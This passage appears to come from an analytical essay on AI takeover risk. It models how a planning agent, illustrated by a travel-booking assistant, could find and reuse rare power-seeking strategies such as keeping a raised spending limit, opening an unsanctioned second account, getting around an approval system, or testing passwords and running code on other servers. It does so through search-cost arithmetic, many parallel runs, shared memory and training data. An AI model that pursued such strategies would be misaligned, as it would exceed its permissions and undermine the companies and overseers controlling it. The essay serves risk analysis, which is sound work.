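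Suppose planning becomes cheaper at the same rate, sixfold a year, and finding a strategy now takes a million times the planner's budget. The planner will be able to find it after log(10⁶) / log(6), or about 7.7 years. But a planner that checks every plan, with ten options per step, can search only log(6) / log(10), or about 0.8 of a step, further each year. Starting from a budget of 200 evaluations, it would need more than 12 years to cover every twelve-step plan.

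The price of running a trained model is a closer measure of the cost of planning. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given score on science, mathematics and programming tests fell five- to tenfold a year from April 2024 to November 2025. Cheaper chips and stronger competition explain part of the fall, and better algorithms alone lowered the price about threefold a year.

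| Yearly gain | What it measures | Years to close a millionfold gap | Extra steps per year without guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Better algorithms for running models | 12.6 | 0.5 |
| 6× | Less training compute for the same ability | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| 10× | Lower price for the same test score (fastest estimate) | 6.0 | 1.0 |

The effect on a planner depends on how the developer limits its search. A dollar limit allows more search whenever compute gets cheaper, while a limit on the number of operations allows more only when algorithms improve. The travel assistant's cap of 200 candidates doesn't allow more in either case, although a better model may propose better candidates.

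Developers have also been raising their budgets. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. Scores on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, improved only about half as fast when the researchers held the cost of running the test fixed. Keeping a planner's budget fixed therefore slows its progress on some tasks but doesn't stop it.

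A planner built on a small model may gain less than these averages suggest. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new algorithms help more in larger training runs. In its example, with invented numbers, one design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run with 100,000 times as much compute four times as efficient.

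### Better guidance

More efficient computation reduces the compute needed to find a plan by the same factor whatever the plan's length, while better guidance saves more on longer plans. Under the upper bound for Levin tree search, doubling the policy's probability for each correct step from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the compute needed to find a twelve-step plan by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, it would take 4.6 years to save as much. For a 24-step plan, matching the same improvement in guidance would take 9.3 years.

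Progress on long tasks suggests that guidance has improved. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it falls to half. Karthik Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this length has doubled every four to seven months for leading models. Unguided search couldn't keep doubling it, because even if computation became ten times cheaper every year, plans would grow by only one step a year, however long they already were.

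An agent with good guidance can complete tasks twice as long if it halves its error rate per step. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct errors, it has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.5 percent, that rises to 138 steps.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic released in December 2026, discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so later training had made them more capable. Kaplan also writes that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and credits rapid progress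 in algorithms.

Some of these gains may come from more planning compute rather than better guidance. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, compared with 137 for GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 had done better in pretraining. Some of o3's lead probably comes from the extra compute it uses to reason at length before answering.

Progress may also be getting faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, driven by models that reason before answering. METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). If efficiency also improved twice as fast, the yearly gain would rise from sixfold to 36-fold, and a millionfold gap would close in under four years. But METR's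 finding doesn't establish that efficiency is improving at that rate, and METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

### Rare strategies across many runs

Suppose each run of the travel assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of finding a particular strategy. Ten million independent runs would find it ten times on average, and the chance that none would find it is about 1 in 22,000. A developer who tested the assistant 10,000 times before release would have a 1 percent chance of seeing the strategy. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about three million tests.

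Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the number of runs also grew 4.6-fold a year, a strategy that turned up once this year would turn up about 21 times two years from now.

However, runs of the same model are not fully independent. Suppose only one task in 10,000 gives the assistant an opening for the strategy, and it then finds the strategy 1 percent of the time. The average chance per task is still one in a million. Ten million varied tasks would produce about ten finds, but repeating an ordinary booking that gives no opening would produce none, even after ten million runs. Tadepalli's model of AI research allows for a related problem, where parallel efforts partly duplicate each other, so doubling the effort less than doubles the rate of progress.

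Extra runs also can't always make up for a lack of ability. Tadepalli objects to models in which enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If a weak model has no chance of understanding a company's approval system, a million copies of it won't find a way around that system, though a stronger model might find one in its first few runs.

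When one run finds a power-seeking strategy, it puts at risk only what that run can reach. If ten travel assistants at ten companies each discover how to keep a higher spending limit, the result is ten local problems, not a shared plan, unless the assistants communicate. A single discovery is more serious if the assistant has access to many companies' accounts, or if the strategy lets it keep acting after the booking ends. In either case, the assistant still has to choose the strategy and carry it out successfully.

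### Reusing a strategy

Once one run has found a strategy, others can use it without repeating the search. Suppose a strategy appears once in 10,000 candidates. If 1,000 travel assistants each consider 200 candidates, about 20 will find it. If the assistants share a memory of plans that worked well, the rest can read the strategy there.

OpenAI deliberately shared ideas among AI agents when it worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explains that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that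 solution. It also collected the most useful ideas from each group of agents and used them to guide other groups, including the one that proved such a breakdown can occur.

A rumor that someone has succeeded can make a search more worthwhile. OpenAI began this work after hearing that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. Willison (2026), a software developer, compares this to computer security, where a rumor of a bug can now be enough for someone to find a way to exploit it. In the easy task from the discussion of search costs, looking for a power-seeking strategy was worth the compute only if the chance of finding one exceeded 20 percent. A report that another assistant had got around the same spending limit could raise the planner's estimate of that chance above 20 percent, even if the report didn't describe the method.

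Training on transcripts could pass a strategy on to every later run. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had used OpenAI's tools for related work, asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI writes that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the unpublished work. It says de-identified data from this use is unlikely to have improved its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility.

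A strategy that appears in one transcript in a million would probably have little effect on training. But if developers train only on the best-scoring one in 1,000 transcripts, and every transcript with the strategy is among them, the strategy appears in one in 1,000 of the transcripts used for training. Developers can remove these transcripts if they recognize the strategy. Publishing a strategy gives it to other agents but also alerts the people who can block it.

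### Long proofs found by search

The Navier–Stokes agents found their solution about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. About 10,000 agents worked at once in the successful group, and the effort on this problem produced about 130 billion tokens of output. If each token had only ten plausible options, 130 billion evaluations would be enough to check every string of 11 tokens. The proof is much longer than that, so the agents must have relied heavily on learned guidance. Their success is strong evidence that search can find a long plan.

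OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result used a large budget, so it isn't evidence that a small one is enough. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems together would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same prices, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of its model during the work, so we can't tell how much of the result came from repeated attempts and how much from better guidance.

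OpenAI's researchers also guided the search by suggesting that some groups of agents look for a proof and others for a disproof, and by encouraging the groups to try different approaches. Stronger models may need less of this help, but even a single prompt could start a very long search.

### How far strategy resembles mathematics

A search system in mathematics can check its results easily. After the agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster and his collaborator Levent Alpöge used Lean to verify their own AI-assisted proof when its English explanation was still barely readable. A system with such a checker can try huge numbers of ideas and keep the one that works, even if nobody yet understands it.

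A less reliable check makes a large search much less useful. Suppose one plan in a million works, and the check wrongly approves one in 1,000 of the plans that fail. Among a million plans, the planner will approve about one that works and 1,000 that don't. If it picks an approved plan at random, it has about a 0.1 percent chance of success. Examining ten million plans doesn't improve these odds, because it produces ten times as many approved plans of both kinds.

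Some power-seeking strategies are almost as easy to check as proofs. An assistant can find out within seconds whether a password works or a program runs on another server, but it can't so easily test whether a finance manager will trust it next year. Unlike a failed proof, which does no harm, a failed login can also set off an alarm, and people may then make the system harder to break into. Short computer intrusions are therefore more like mathematics than strategies for lasting control are. Those strategies also require an agent to stay consistent over many steps.

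Even a perfect checker tests only the goal that someone has written down. OpenAI's solution applies a smooth outside force to the fluid, which the official problem allows. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the solution seems eligible for the $1 million prize only through a "controversial loophole". The agents didn't have to discover this route, because OpenAI had assigned some groups the version with the force and others the version without it. But a planner that can check only whether travel costs fell could accept a plan that satisfies the company's instructions in a way nobody intended.

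### Ordinary solutions and users' wishes

Stronger models also find ordinary solutions sooner. Suppose the travel assistant stops at the first acceptable plan, and that acceptable ordinary plans appear once in 100 candidates and power-seeking ones once in 10,000. A power-seeking plan then comes first about 1 percent of the time. If a stronger model finds acceptable ordinary plans once in five candidates and power-seeking ones once in 1,000, a power-seeking plan comes first only about 0.5 percent of the time, even though such plans are ten times easier to find.

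If the assistant instead always compares all 200 candidates, its chance of considering the power-seeking plan rises from 2 percent to 18 percent. Developers may also give a stronger model harder tasks, where unusual plans are more useful.

A stronger model may be better at inferring what its users want. It might infer that the travel desk would object to a second account even if no policy mentions one. This can help the model respect that objection, as the policy reminder did for the two Gemini models in *Instrumental Choices*, but doesn't guarantee that it will. If the assistant's chance of considering a power-seeking plan rises from 2 to 18 percent, its chance of choosing the plan would have to fall from 50 percent to about 5.5 percent to keep the overall risk the same.

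A reliable aversion to such plans is also a better safeguard over many runs than the difficulty of finding them. Each run is another chance to find a rare strategy, but a model that always rejects the strategy will not use it in any of the ten million runs. If the model instead accepts the strategy once in every 1,000 finds, the ten finds expected in those runs give it about a 1 percent chance of using the strategy at least once.
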